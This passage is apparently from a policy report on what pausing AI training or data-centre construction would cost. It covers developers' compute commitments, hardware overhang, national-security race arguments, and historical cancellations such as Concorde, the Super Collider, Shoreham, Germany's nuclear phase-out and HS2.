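A ban on new construction costs the owner of a finished campus nothing. But if the ban kept another developer from connecting a finished building, that developer would owe about $1.6 billion a year on the facility while earning nothing from it.

During a training pause, the campus's income no longer covers the cost of the site, but it is still more than eight times the running costs, so the owner has no reason to switch the campus off.

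The loss from a training pause also depends on how many companies take part. In the shortage of late 2026, one developer could probably have rented out its spare chips at close to the full price. If every developer stopped training at once, so much capacity would come onto the market that prices would fall, even for chips already serving customers. The table leaves out this effect, as well as the extra revenue that investors expect from more capable models, which could be much larger than the present income from training.

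On these assumptions, a six-month training pause would cost the owner $1–2 billion in revenue, and a six-month shutdown would cost $5 billion. A minister who said either would throw away a $38 billion investment would greatly exaggerate the loss. It would also be wrong to add the cost of the building and computers to the lost revenue, because the owner has to pay for them with or without a pause.

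The owner bears these losses. A shutdown, unlike a training pause, would also cut off the people and businesses that use existing models, many of whom value the service at more than they pay.

### Money spent and money promised

AI developers that rent their computers have sunk less money than the size of the buildout suggests, but they have committed to large future payments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Whether these commitments should affect a decision to pause depends on what happens to the payments if the company stops.

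| Kind of money | If the company carries on | If it stops | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already spent | Gone | Gone | None |
| Promised, with no way out | Must pay | Must pay | Does not change which choice is better, but the company still needs the cash |
| Promised, with a right to cancel | Must pay | Pays until the notice period ends | A cost of carrying on |

The headline value of a contract can be much larger than the amount the buyer is committed to pay. According to the investment site InterCapital, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus clusters, up to $45 billion in all. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to paying about $3.75 billion at any time, a twelfth of the headline value.

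Other promises are firmer, and some involve a third party. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes about $35 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease. The chip company Broadcom has agreed, on certain conditions, to support much of the financing if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom could therefore lose money if a pause led Anthropic to default, which gives it a reason to oppose a pause.

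Payments that a company cannot escape make a full shutdown much more dangerous for it than a pause in training. If Anthropic's payments are spread evenly over the year, about $35 billion falls due in six months. At the October run rate of $81 billion a year, six months of revenue is about $40 billion. Anthropic could then cover its computing bills during a six-month training pause, with only about $5 billion left for staff and everything else. In a full shutdown, it would owe most of the same bills and have no revenue, so it would need new investors or more time to pay its suppliers.

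Even the training pause depends on customers staying, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they can leave at any time. If Anthropic paused alone, many might move to a competitor with a newer model. A pause that covered every developer would remove most of that risk. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, so money it could have saved by cancelling rent would already be spent.

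### Would hardware pile up during a pause?

A common objection to a training pause is that it would create a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing capacity that developers could turn to training as soon as the pause ended. If available capacity doubled every year, the first model trained after a two-year pause could use four times as much computing as the last one before it. If better methods also halved the computing needed each year, the new model would be equivalent to one trained with 16 times as much. Two years of progress might then arrive within months, whereas without the pause developers would have released models of intermediate size that safety researchers could have studied in turn.

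If hardware and methods improve no faster during a pause than they would have without one, the jump afterwards would at most return AI to its old trend. Society would still have had two more years to write laws and study existing models. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much safety researchers can learn without new models. If most of their progress comes from testing each new model, they could lose more from a sudden jump than they gained from the pause.

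History offers few examples of this kind of catching up, and the land speed record is probably the closest. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend. The shortage of examples is somewhat reassuring, but governments have seldom halted a technology and then lifted all restrictions while its main component kept improving. Very little money depends on the land speed record, whereas AI companies would have strong reasons to use their spare capacity at once.

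The size of the overhang also depends on whether companies keep buying chips. Because AI is one of the main markets for chips, a full shutdown would remove most of the reason to buy more. A construction ban would limit the build-up directly, although owners could still put newer chips into existing halls. During a training pause, owners would still earn income from existing models, which would make the pause affordable for them but also allow hardware to accumulate. If demand were as strong as in late 2026, that income would pay for many more data centres.

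A government could combine a training pause with limits on new capacity. This would reduce the overhang but impose losses on builders as well as AI developers. It could also raise the limit on the size of training runs in steps after the pause, but developers with spare chips would then have a strong reason to lobby for larger steps.

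## How claims of strategic importance change the decision

A government weighing a pause may consider the risk that a rival country will pull ahead, which doesn't appear in any company's accounts. If ministers believe that AI will decide which country is strongest, they will care little about losing a few billion dollars or about evidence that a project will be unprofitable.

### What the claim changes

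The clearest effect is on the price of delay. For the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre. They estimate that opening a year late costs an American site $543 million, a little over 5 percent of its lifetime value of about $10 billion. A minister who thinks the site is strategically important will add a second term:

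cost of delay = owner's loss + p × L

L is the harm to the country if a rival takes a decisive lead, and p is how much the delay raises the chance of that. With invented values of $10 trillion for L and one in 10,000 for p, the second term is $1 billion, nearly twice the owner's loss. Nobody can measure p, so whoever chooses its value largely determines the answer.

One site of this size would hardly change the balance between two countries, so its p is probably tiny. People still apply the argument to single sites. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Stalling on AI helps China. Unchecked growth shifts the bill to families* (2026), the corporate strategist Jacqueline Cartier describes one side of the debate as treating every local delay as "a direct gift to Beijing".

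The same calculation can also justify waiting. If rushing raises the chance of an equally costly accident by one in 10,000, waiting avoids an expected loss of $1 billion.

Strategic claims also make it harder to judge whether a project is worth its cost, because a benefit such as national leadership has no revenue forecast that could turn out wrong. Dutch politicians turned to such a claim when the economic case for the Betuweroute weakened.

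In international relations, securitisation means turning an ordinary issue into a security threat. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to AI and explains that officials have to persuade an audience, such as a legislature, to accept both the threat and unusual measures against it. Security agencies have an advantage here because they can classify information and limit who takes part, so critics cannot check the forecasts.

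According to the theory, people accept abstract threats more readily than ones they can compare with their own experience. If so, claims of strategic importance should be more persuasive for advanced models, whose development few people see, than for a data centre whose noise the neighbours can hear.

### Concorde and its American rival

In November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, with no provision for either country to withdraw. A new British government wanted to cancel in 1964 because of the rising cost, but France refused. British ministers received legal advice that France could claim heavy damages at the International Court of Justice, and they carried on. The estimated cost of development rose from £150–170 million in 1962 to more than £1 billion by the time Concorde entered service in 1976, partly because of inflation. Only 14 Concordes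 flew for airlines, all for the two countries' state-owned carriers.

President John F. Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in 1963 and presented it as a way to keep the country's lead in aviation. Supporters could point to two foreign competitors, the Anglo-French Concorde and a Soviet airliner. Congress still ended the funding in March 1971, by 51 votes to 46 in the Senate, after the programme had cost taxpayers roughly $1 billion.

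Both programmes had a race story behind them, so the story alone cannot explain why only Concorde survived. They differed in several other ways.

| | Concorde | American programme |
|---|---|---|
| Legal commitment | Treaty with no way to withdraw | Money that Congress voted each year |
| Who could stop it | The two governments together | Congress |
| Progress by March 1971 | Prototypes had been flying for two years | No finished prototype |
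| Likely buyers | State-owned airlines | Mostly private airlines |
| Opposition | Critics in both countries, with little power over the budget | National campaign over noise and cost, with allies in Congress |

Secrecy also failed in the United States. In 1969 a panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin advised the White House to end the programme. The Nixon administration withheld the panel's report, but Garwin then testified against the aircraft in Congress. The House voted to revive the programme in May 1971, but the Senate refused after Boeing, the builder, said restarting would cost much more.

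Two cases that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference mattered most. The treaty seems the best single explanation, because the British government wanted to cancel but concluded that it could not do so cheaply. OpenAI's planned Ohio campus could be hard to stop for the same reason, since it relies on a trade deal with Japan.

### AI infrastructure as a national priority

President Donald Trump launched Stargate at the White House in January 2025, although private investors were to pay for it. OpenAI promised in its announcement that the project would secure American leadership in AI and provide a "strategic capability" for national security, and Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. Crusoe had already begun building the first site, at Abilene, in 2024, so the strategic claim did not create that site, but it may have helped the partners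 seek power, permits and money for the others.

Six months later Trump signed Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It describes AI data centres and their power supplies as part of plans for technologies "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership". A data centre or a supplier's project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four conditions:

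- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand
- it protects national security
- one of four cabinet secretaries designates it

A large commercial data centre can therefore qualify on size alone, without contributing anything to national security.

Under the order, the Commerce Department is to offer support that could include loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives. Agencies are to exempt more construction work from environmental review and offer federal land, including land on military bases. They must also presume that aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not give the government substantial control over it and does not by itself trigger an environmental review. On a $38 billion campus, the government could guarantee almost $19 billion of loans under that presumption.

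The order has not removed every obstacle, since Project Jupiter's pipeline still faced a full federal review. The strategic argument also predates the order, which replaced one that President Joe Biden had signed in January 2025. Biden's order also aimed to advance American leadership in AI infrastructure. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026), a policy brief for the research institute Data Society, describes the Trump administration's approach as industrial policy, although many people see it simply as deregulation.

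The administration and its allies have also tried to limit state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which starts from the claim that AI leadership will promote American security and "dominance across many domains".

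The order seeks to replace differing state AI laws with a single, light federal standard. However, *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*, a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, lists data-centre infrastructure, other than general permitting reforms, among the exceptions. States would thus lose power over the models that companies develop but keep much of their power over where companies build.

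Congress has since considered narrower versions. A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A national standard can therefore be stricter than the state laws it replaces.

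### Carnegie's case for a democratic lead

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a careful case for building quickly. They argue that a country can tax and inspect data centres on its soil and influence how companies use them. If democracies host most of the world's computing power, they can shape the rules for advanced AI. Authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl, and could use AI to make repression cheaper. A close race would also push democracies to take less care over safety, so a clear lead would give them time for oversight.

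They recommend more limited policies than this might suggest. They want faster permits and grid connections for projects that meet public conditions, such as using clean energy or paying for grid improvements, and they oppose spending scarce public money on subsidies. They write that democracies need "a shift in relative progress", not an overall acceleration. A slowdown that also covered China would be compatible with that aim.

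They also think sunk costs give the host government leverage, because a company cannot move a building it has spent billions of dollars on. Research on lock-in instead emphasises the danger that the government will come to depend on the building. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much tax and electricity revenue the site brings in, and on whether the government has guaranteed any of its debt.

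The paper's own figures suggest that the United States would keep its lead through a short halt to construction. In 2025 it had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI computing capacity, and China had 14 percent. The paper estimates that China made at most 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States that year. Count each percent of 2025 world capacity as one unit, and suppose American capacity would normally double in a year, adding 75 units, while China makes 4 percent as many chips and adds 3. If the United States added nothing that year, its lead would narrow from 75 against 14 to 75 against 17.

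This rough calculation leaves out chips that China imports, smuggles or rents abroad. It also does not account for the chips that American sites could not take, which their makers would try to sell elsewhere.

The strategic objection to one country pausing model development is stronger than the objection to a construction moratorium of the same length. A country can be years ahead in chips but only months ahead in models, so a pause in development is more likely to lose it the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months.

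### Does the race story protect companies?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that companies have made AI's present path look inevitable and essential to American power. Government support then protects them from the consequences of risky investments, much as a bailout would. Government contracts guarantee some demand, while federal land, permits and subsidies reduce the risk to investors. The institute notes that by April 2025 the Department of Energy had identified 16 federal sites for data centres. Yau, Haugen and colleagues describe the result in *AI First* as a sense that AI is "too strategic to fail".

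One of the institute's examples is weak. The institute presents Stargate as a response to R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and places the announcement within weeks of the model's release. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and OpenAI announced Stargate the next day, so the partners must have planned it before R1's release. The institute's broader argument does not depend on this example. However, its evidence that companies benefit from the race story is stronger than its evidence that officials would otherwise have regulated them.

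There is good evidence that companies use the story of an AI race with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the federal AI Action Plan, including in every policy proposal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The veto does not prove that the campaign influenced him, though it may have.

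Some supporters of the industry also present critics as helping China. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists, Doug Kelly, head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to stop Americans building data centres. He said that politicians who wanted more regulation were "walking right into it". Whether China spreads such propaganda has no bearing on whether a particular data centre will raise voters' electricity bills.

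In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race, and not only the race itself, could do harm by encouraging developers to neglect safety and by raising the risk of conflict. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real competition. Each side may speed up because it expects the other to do so, which makes the expectation come true. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar argument from contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection.

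Later work has examined whether AI competition is a "race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole because AI has many civilian uses, but they accept that military AI could produce one. Transformer adds that China's main AI strategy does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most tasks. The strategy focuses on spreading existing AI through the economy, though China's latest five-year plan does mention exploring ways to develop general AI.

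Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, but denies that deregulation helps them win. In his view, leads disappear too quickly to justify permanent losses of safety, good rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and weaker oversight makes it easier to carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons. Some of his evidence on regulation and innovation comes from environmental law and may not apply to AI. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, offers a closer example, since Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. This shows that rapid growth can follow regulation, but not that regulation caused the growth.

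Carnegie's researchers and these critics disagree mainly about how China would respond to American restraint. If China would build as fast as it could regardless, changing the rhetoric would achieve little. If Chinese officials are partly reacting to American plans, milder language could make an agreement easier. The evidence for the second view is limited. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research institute New America, recalls a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference saying that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

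### What the public will accept

Most Americans say it is important for their country to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 people rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults, only 22 percent thought it was not too important or not at all important. RAND infers that the public wants the country to make winning the race a top priority, but its survey question did not involve a trade-off.

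People answer differently when a question includes a trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment. In this method, people judge invented policies whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate each feature's effect. In all seven countries studied, people preferred policies that put safety ahead of innovation. On average, they also preferred international rules to national ones.

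An older experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), tested the race message itself by randomly assigning Americans to read one of three short articles or none. An article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China changed their views little. An article warning that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 percent. A third article, which gave a similar warning but appealed to common humanity, had little effect.

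However, everyone in the experiment, including the group given no article, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment could therefore measure only the effect of adding nationalist language to that claim. Its questions were also about military spending and cooperation with China, not data centres or pauses.

The race story may have more influence on officials than on voters. Sacks told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. She knows the policy world well, but no experiment has tested her claim on officials.

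### When strategic importance leads to restriction

If a technology is vital to national power, a government also has a reason to control who uses it. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting chips they could not import by using overseas data centres.

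The rule could slow development considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Data centres that serve Chinese customers could lose revenue, but the rule does not stop anyone from building.

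In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), on the news site Digg, the agency wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. On 5 December they issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced new safeguards and restricted access to the findings, but no pause.

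The NSA's request is closer to a development pause than the chip rule is, because it concerns the work of leading American companies, but it is much narrower than a halt to training more capable models. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

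The table separates the effects of these measures on construction and development.

| Measure | Construction of data centres | Development of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14318 | Speeds up federal approval and may add finance | More computing power later |
| Executive Order 14365 | Leaves states much of their control over sites | Seeks to override state rules |
| Senate draft | No direct limit reported | Would let the government block unsafe models |
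| Chip licensing rule | May reduce demand from Chinese customers abroad | Slows Chinese developers |
| NSA request | None | Would pause one field of research at two American companies |

Officials tend to speed up AI when they mainly fear that a rival will have more of it, and to restrict it when they fear that a particular capability will spread. Both fears can support export controls, but people who want to beat China disagree about chip exports. The Biden administration restricted them to slow Chinese developers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that America wins if the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell more of it.

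Restrictions are also politically easier when foreigners bear most of the cost, as with the chip rule, or when a security agency can point to a specific harm, as with cryptography. A general pause on more capable models has neither advantage, because the costs would fall on large American companies and the benefits would depend on disputed forecasts.

Officials who now oppose a pause on national security grounds might support one if they came to see their own country's models as a security threat. But if security agencies ran the pause, they could exempt military work and keep the evidence secret. A rival government that could not see what had stopped would have little reason to stop as well.

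## Large projects that were stopped or redirected

Governments and companies do abandon large projects, usually before much construction has taken place. The best evidence comes from American nuclear power, because researchers can count every reactor that utilities ordered, not just the notorious failures.

### Cancelled nuclear plants

By the end of 1982, American utilities had cancelled 100 of the 251 reactors they had ordered, representing 45 percent of the ordered capacity, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The agency counted only reactors for which a utility had ordered the main steam-producing equipment, because announcing a plant cost almost nothing. Counting plans as well gives a higher rate. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023) puts cancelled plans at 172 GW,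 more than the country's operating, retired and prospective capacity combined.

Most of the 100 reactors were still on paper.

| Stage reached before cancellation | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Ordered | 100 |
| Utility had applied for a construction permit | 71 |
| Utility had a permit or limited permission to start work | 30 |
| Construction had started | 18 |

None of the 18 was more than 27 percent complete. The agency's figures also give a minimum cancellation rate for reactors on which construction had begun. At the end of 1982, utilities still had 151 reactors on order and had not started building at least four of them. Construction had therefore begun on at most 165 reactors (the other 147 plus the 18 cancelled ones), and utilities had cancelled at least 11 percent of those.

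The agency listed another 18 reactors as at risk, and utilities later finished only three of them. Eleven of the other 15 were already under construction, which raises the minimum share to 29 out of 165, or about 18 percent. One of them, Hartsville A-1 in Tennessee, was 44 percent complete in mid-1982 and had cost at least $900 million. The true rate is higher because utilities also gave up on reactors that were not on the list. Owners converted two of these projects, the nearly finished Zimmer plant in Ohio to coal and the Midland plant in Michigan to gas.

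Utilities blamed lower forecasts of electricity demand for 52 of the first 100 cancellations, trouble raising money for 44 and changing regulation for 38, often giving more than one reason. They had spent about $10 billion on the 100 reactors. The agency estimated that if regulators let a utility recover the cost of a typical cancelled plant over ten years, investors would bear 28 percent of the cost, electricity customers 30 percent and taxpayers 43 percent. Taxpayers would bear a share because the utility could deduct the loss from its taxable income. Managers could therefore cancel a plant without their shareholders losing most of the money. The agency noted that the deduction encouraged utilities to cancel plants at a later stage than they otherwise would have.

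### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider would have smashed protons together in a 54-mile oval tunnel under Texas. President Ronald Reagan backed it in 1987, and KIII, a Texas television station, quotes him saying the country "must maintain the leading edge in science and technology".

The Christian Science Monitor's *SSC Chronology* shows the estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider rising from $5.9 billion to $8.25 billion in 1990 and to $11–15 billion by 1993. Roy Schwitters, who directed the project, told KIII that the first design had left out important parts. Changing the opening of the beam tube by one centimetre added $1 billion.

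Congress ended the collider project in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent more than $2 billion. It was about 20 percent complete, with 14.5 miles of tunnel dug and 2,100 staff. *Looking Back* (1993), a news report by the American Institute of Physics, lists the rising cost, pressure to cut the budget deficit, poor accounting and a lack of foreign money among the reasons. Few opponents attacked the science. In the decisive House vote, 81 of the 113 new members voting opposed the collider, and many of them had campaigned on cutting spending. President Bill Clinton supported the collider but did not push very hard for it.

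The same Congress kept funding the space station, which AIP says had many of the same problems as the collider but supported far more jobs, spread more widely across the country. This comparison is more informative than the collider's history alone because the same politicians faced the same deficit in both decisions.

Congress used the $640 million meant for that year's construction to close the Super Collider, and full-time staff received up to 90 days' pay. According to a 1994 AIP article, Texas's attorney general had put a legal claim on virtually every magnet, injector part and computer. A chemical company bought the main site in 2012. That July, physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, announced they had probably found the Higgs boson, a particle the Super Collider might have found first.

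### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company expected its Shoreham nuclear plant, east of New York City, to cost $75 million, according to *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993). *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard* (Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli, 2023) puts the final cost at $6 billion, 80 times the first estimate. Ross and Staw studied Shoreham because almost all research on escalation of commitment had studied individuals rather than organisations.

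In 1979, while Shoreham was under construction, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Federal regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and then required approved evacuation plans. In 1983 Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, decided that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in a plan. New York's new governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county. The company finished the plant anyway and tested it at low power.

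In 1989, the year federal regulators licensed Shoreham to run at full power, the company agreed to hand the plant over to a state authority for one dollar. In return, the state supported higher electricity rates that kept the company solvent. Customers thus paid most of the cost of a plant that never operated commercially. The authority dismantled the reactor and sent its barely used fuel to another nuclear plant.

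Local opposition blocked Shoreham for six years, but the company gave up only once it could do so without going bankrupt. Because both factors were present, we cannot tell whether either alone would have been enough to stop the project.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany closed nuclear plants that had been running for decades. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce. Chancellor Angela Merkel's later government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in late 2010, but reversed that decision a few months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Eight of the 17 reactors closed for good in 2011, and most of the others closed in stages over the next decade. The last three ran until April 2023, a few months longer than planned, because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's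 invasion of Ukraine.

The reactors were between 22 and 36 years old in 2011, so their owners mainly lost future income rather than the cost of construction. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but ruled that the government owed some companies compensation for electricity they could no longer produce, although the 2002 limits had allowed it. The court also ruled that the government owed compensation for investments companies had made during the few months when the extension was in force.

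In 2021 the government agreed to pay €2.43 billion, of which the Swedish company Vattenfall received €1.43 billion and the German company RWE €880 million. Vattenfall dropped an international claim for about €4.7 billion. The owners still had to dismantle the plants, but a public fund had taken over the storage of their waste in return for about €24 billion.

The 2010 extension made the phase-out more expensive because it gave companies a promise they could rely on. A government that expects to restrict an industry later can save money by not promising otherwise.

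### The northern leg of HS2

HS2 is a high-speed railway from London to Birmingham, which Britain originally planned to extend to Manchester and Leeds. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak cancelled the extension, known as Phase 2, in October 2023. The National Audit Office's *HS2* (2024) reports that the government cited rising costs, repeated delays, a worse ratio of benefits to costs, and less business travel since the pandemic. The organisations that build and run the railways had no part in the decision.

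The cancelled Phase 2 accounted for only £2.3 billion of the £30.1 billion spent on HS2 by March 2024. Contractors had drilled boreholes and moved gas pipes, but had not begun substantial construction. Seven months before cancelling Phase 2, the government had paused major work on the next section for two years to save money, which also kept the cost of cancelling it low.

The government said it would spend the money on other transport projects. It kept going with Phase 1, from London to Birmingham, after comparing the benefits of finishing with the remaining costs. The calculation also counted the cost of making abandoned sites safe, which the government would avoid by carrying on:

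benefit–cost ratio = benefits ÷ (cost of finishing − cost of cancelling)

The formula rightly leaves out sunk costs, but the ratio is very sensitive to changes in the estimates when the costs of finishing and cancelling are close. Suppose the benefits are £30 billion, finishing costs £60 billion and cancelling costs £40 billion. The ratio is 1.5. If the estimated cost of cancelling rises to £50 billion, the ratio doubles to 3, although the railway's benefits and the cost of finishing it are unchanged.

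Something similar happened to HS2. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of cancelling Phase 1 rose from about £11 billion in 2023 to £33–58 billion in 2026, while finishing would cost £46.8–61.7 billion. The benefit–cost ratio rose from 1.1–1.8 to 1.5–6.4 even though the railway became more expensive. If the government had known the 2026 costs when it approved construction in 2020, the ratio would have been 0.3–0.4. HS2 Ltd, the public company building the line, produced the new cancellation estimate and calls it highly uncertain. The company would also lose most of its work if the government cancelled, so outsiders should check the estimate before anyone relies on it.

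Some of the infrastructure for Phase 2 will exist despite the cancellation. Birmingham's new station will have seven platforms although its trains need only three, because changing the design would cost more. By March 2026, the government had spent £643 million on land and property for Phase 2. It plans to sell what it no longer needs, but in January 2026 it decided to keep some of the land for a future line to Manchester. *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* (Vickers, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, who was outraged by the cancellation, is now prime minister and plans to bring the link back.

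### Conditions for exit

| | Super Collider | Shoreham | German phase-out | HS2 Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New decision-makers | New president and many new members of Congress | New state governor | None in 2011 | New prime minister, same party |
| Accident or new evidence | Higher costs | Three Mile Island | Fukushima | Higher costs, less business travel |
| Alternative | Other spending, or research at CERN | Other power plants | Renewables, coal and gas | Other transport projects |
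| Who absorbed the loss | Taxpayers | Mostly electricity customers | Taxpayers and plant owners | Taxpayers |
| Foreign rival | CERN | None | None | None |

All four cases had new evidence, an alternative and someone to absorb the loss. But so did HS2's Phase 1, which the government is still building. Phase 1 was much further along, so finishing it looked cheaper than stopping. The nuclear record also suggests that the stage of construction matters a great deal, since utilities made most of their cancellations before building anything.

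Three of the cases involved new decision-makers, though Merkel's reversal shows that a change of course doesn't require them. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, a study of a working organisation, found conditional support for the idea that escalation falls when someone other than the original decision-maker makes the later decisions.

Governments can also stop a project that has a foreign rival. Congress cancelled the Super Collider even though CERN was planning the Large Hadron Collider, and it ended the American supersonic airliner while Concorde went ahead. CERN may even have made it easier to cancel the Super Collider, because American physicists could work there instead.

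These four cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Researchers are drawn to projects with large sums and public fights, and a company that quietly drops a project after two years of planning leaves them little to study. Juarez Cornelio and colleagues examined 30 megaprojects that ended during construction, 18 of them nuclear, and found that governments almost always made the final decision. They list social or political problems as a cause in all 30, but they included no completed projects for comparison. They also left out projects that stopped and later resumed, which would be the best evidence on pauses. In an earlier paper, *What does it take to kill a megaproject?* (2021), the same researchers describe leaving a megaproject unfinished at an advanced stage as uncommon.

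### How far the cases apply to AI

The nuclear cancellations show how construction could slow without a government ban. Dozens of utilities cut back around the same time because their demand forecasts had fallen, and AI companies could do the same if revenue growth slowed. But most utilities could cancel a plant without losing customers to a competitor, because their customers could not switch. An AI company that cancels a campus may lose customers to one that keeps building, and a rival may take over the site, as Microsoft did at Abilene. Even if construction slowed, companies could keep training models on the chips they already had.

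Congress could cancel the Super Collider with a vote because it provided most of the money. No legislature has that power over the AI buildout, which has many private funders and supports jobs in many states. The collider also had produced no results after its first $2 billion, whereas AI companies release better models while their data centres are still under construction. Each release gives supporters new results to cite, so disappointing revenue can look like a reason to wait for the next model. This makes it harder to tell when a programme is failing.

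Shoreham shows that permission to build does not have to include permission to operate. A government could let a company finish a data-centre campus but forbid it from training models above a certain size there. The owner would lose less than Shoreham's did, because the campus could still run existing models. But a rule covering only one campus would achieve little, because the company could train larger models elsewhere.

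Germany's nuclear phase-out is the closest precedent for a pause in AI development, because one law applied to several competing companies and ended an activity that was already profitable. An AI pause would be harder to maintain, though, because users can tell when a foreign model is better, while German customers barely noticed which plants their electricity came from. Power lines also limited how much nuclear electricity Germany could import, but a foreign AI model can serve customers almost anywhere unless a government blocks it. Compensation would also be harder to settle, because nobody knows how much a model that was never trained would have earned, while the German court could use the amount of electricity that the 2002 law still allowed each reactor to produce.

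HS2 suggests that stopping a campus costs least between phases, before contractors start on the next group of buildings. Construction could resume later if the developer kept the land and the grid connection. But a railway to Manchester would be about as useful after a three-year delay, whereas a campus would need different chips, and perhaps different power and cooling.

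## Attempts to slow data-centre construction and AI development

If heavy investment makes stopping harder, we would expect governments that restrict data centres to exempt those already built or approved, and AI companies to accept only pauses that leave most of their income intact. Both have mostly happened since 2019, but other factors could also explain them. Planning authorities usually exempt existing buildings in any industry because closing them invites compensation claims, and AI companies have reasons to keep going that are unrelated to past spending.

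### Singapore and Dublin

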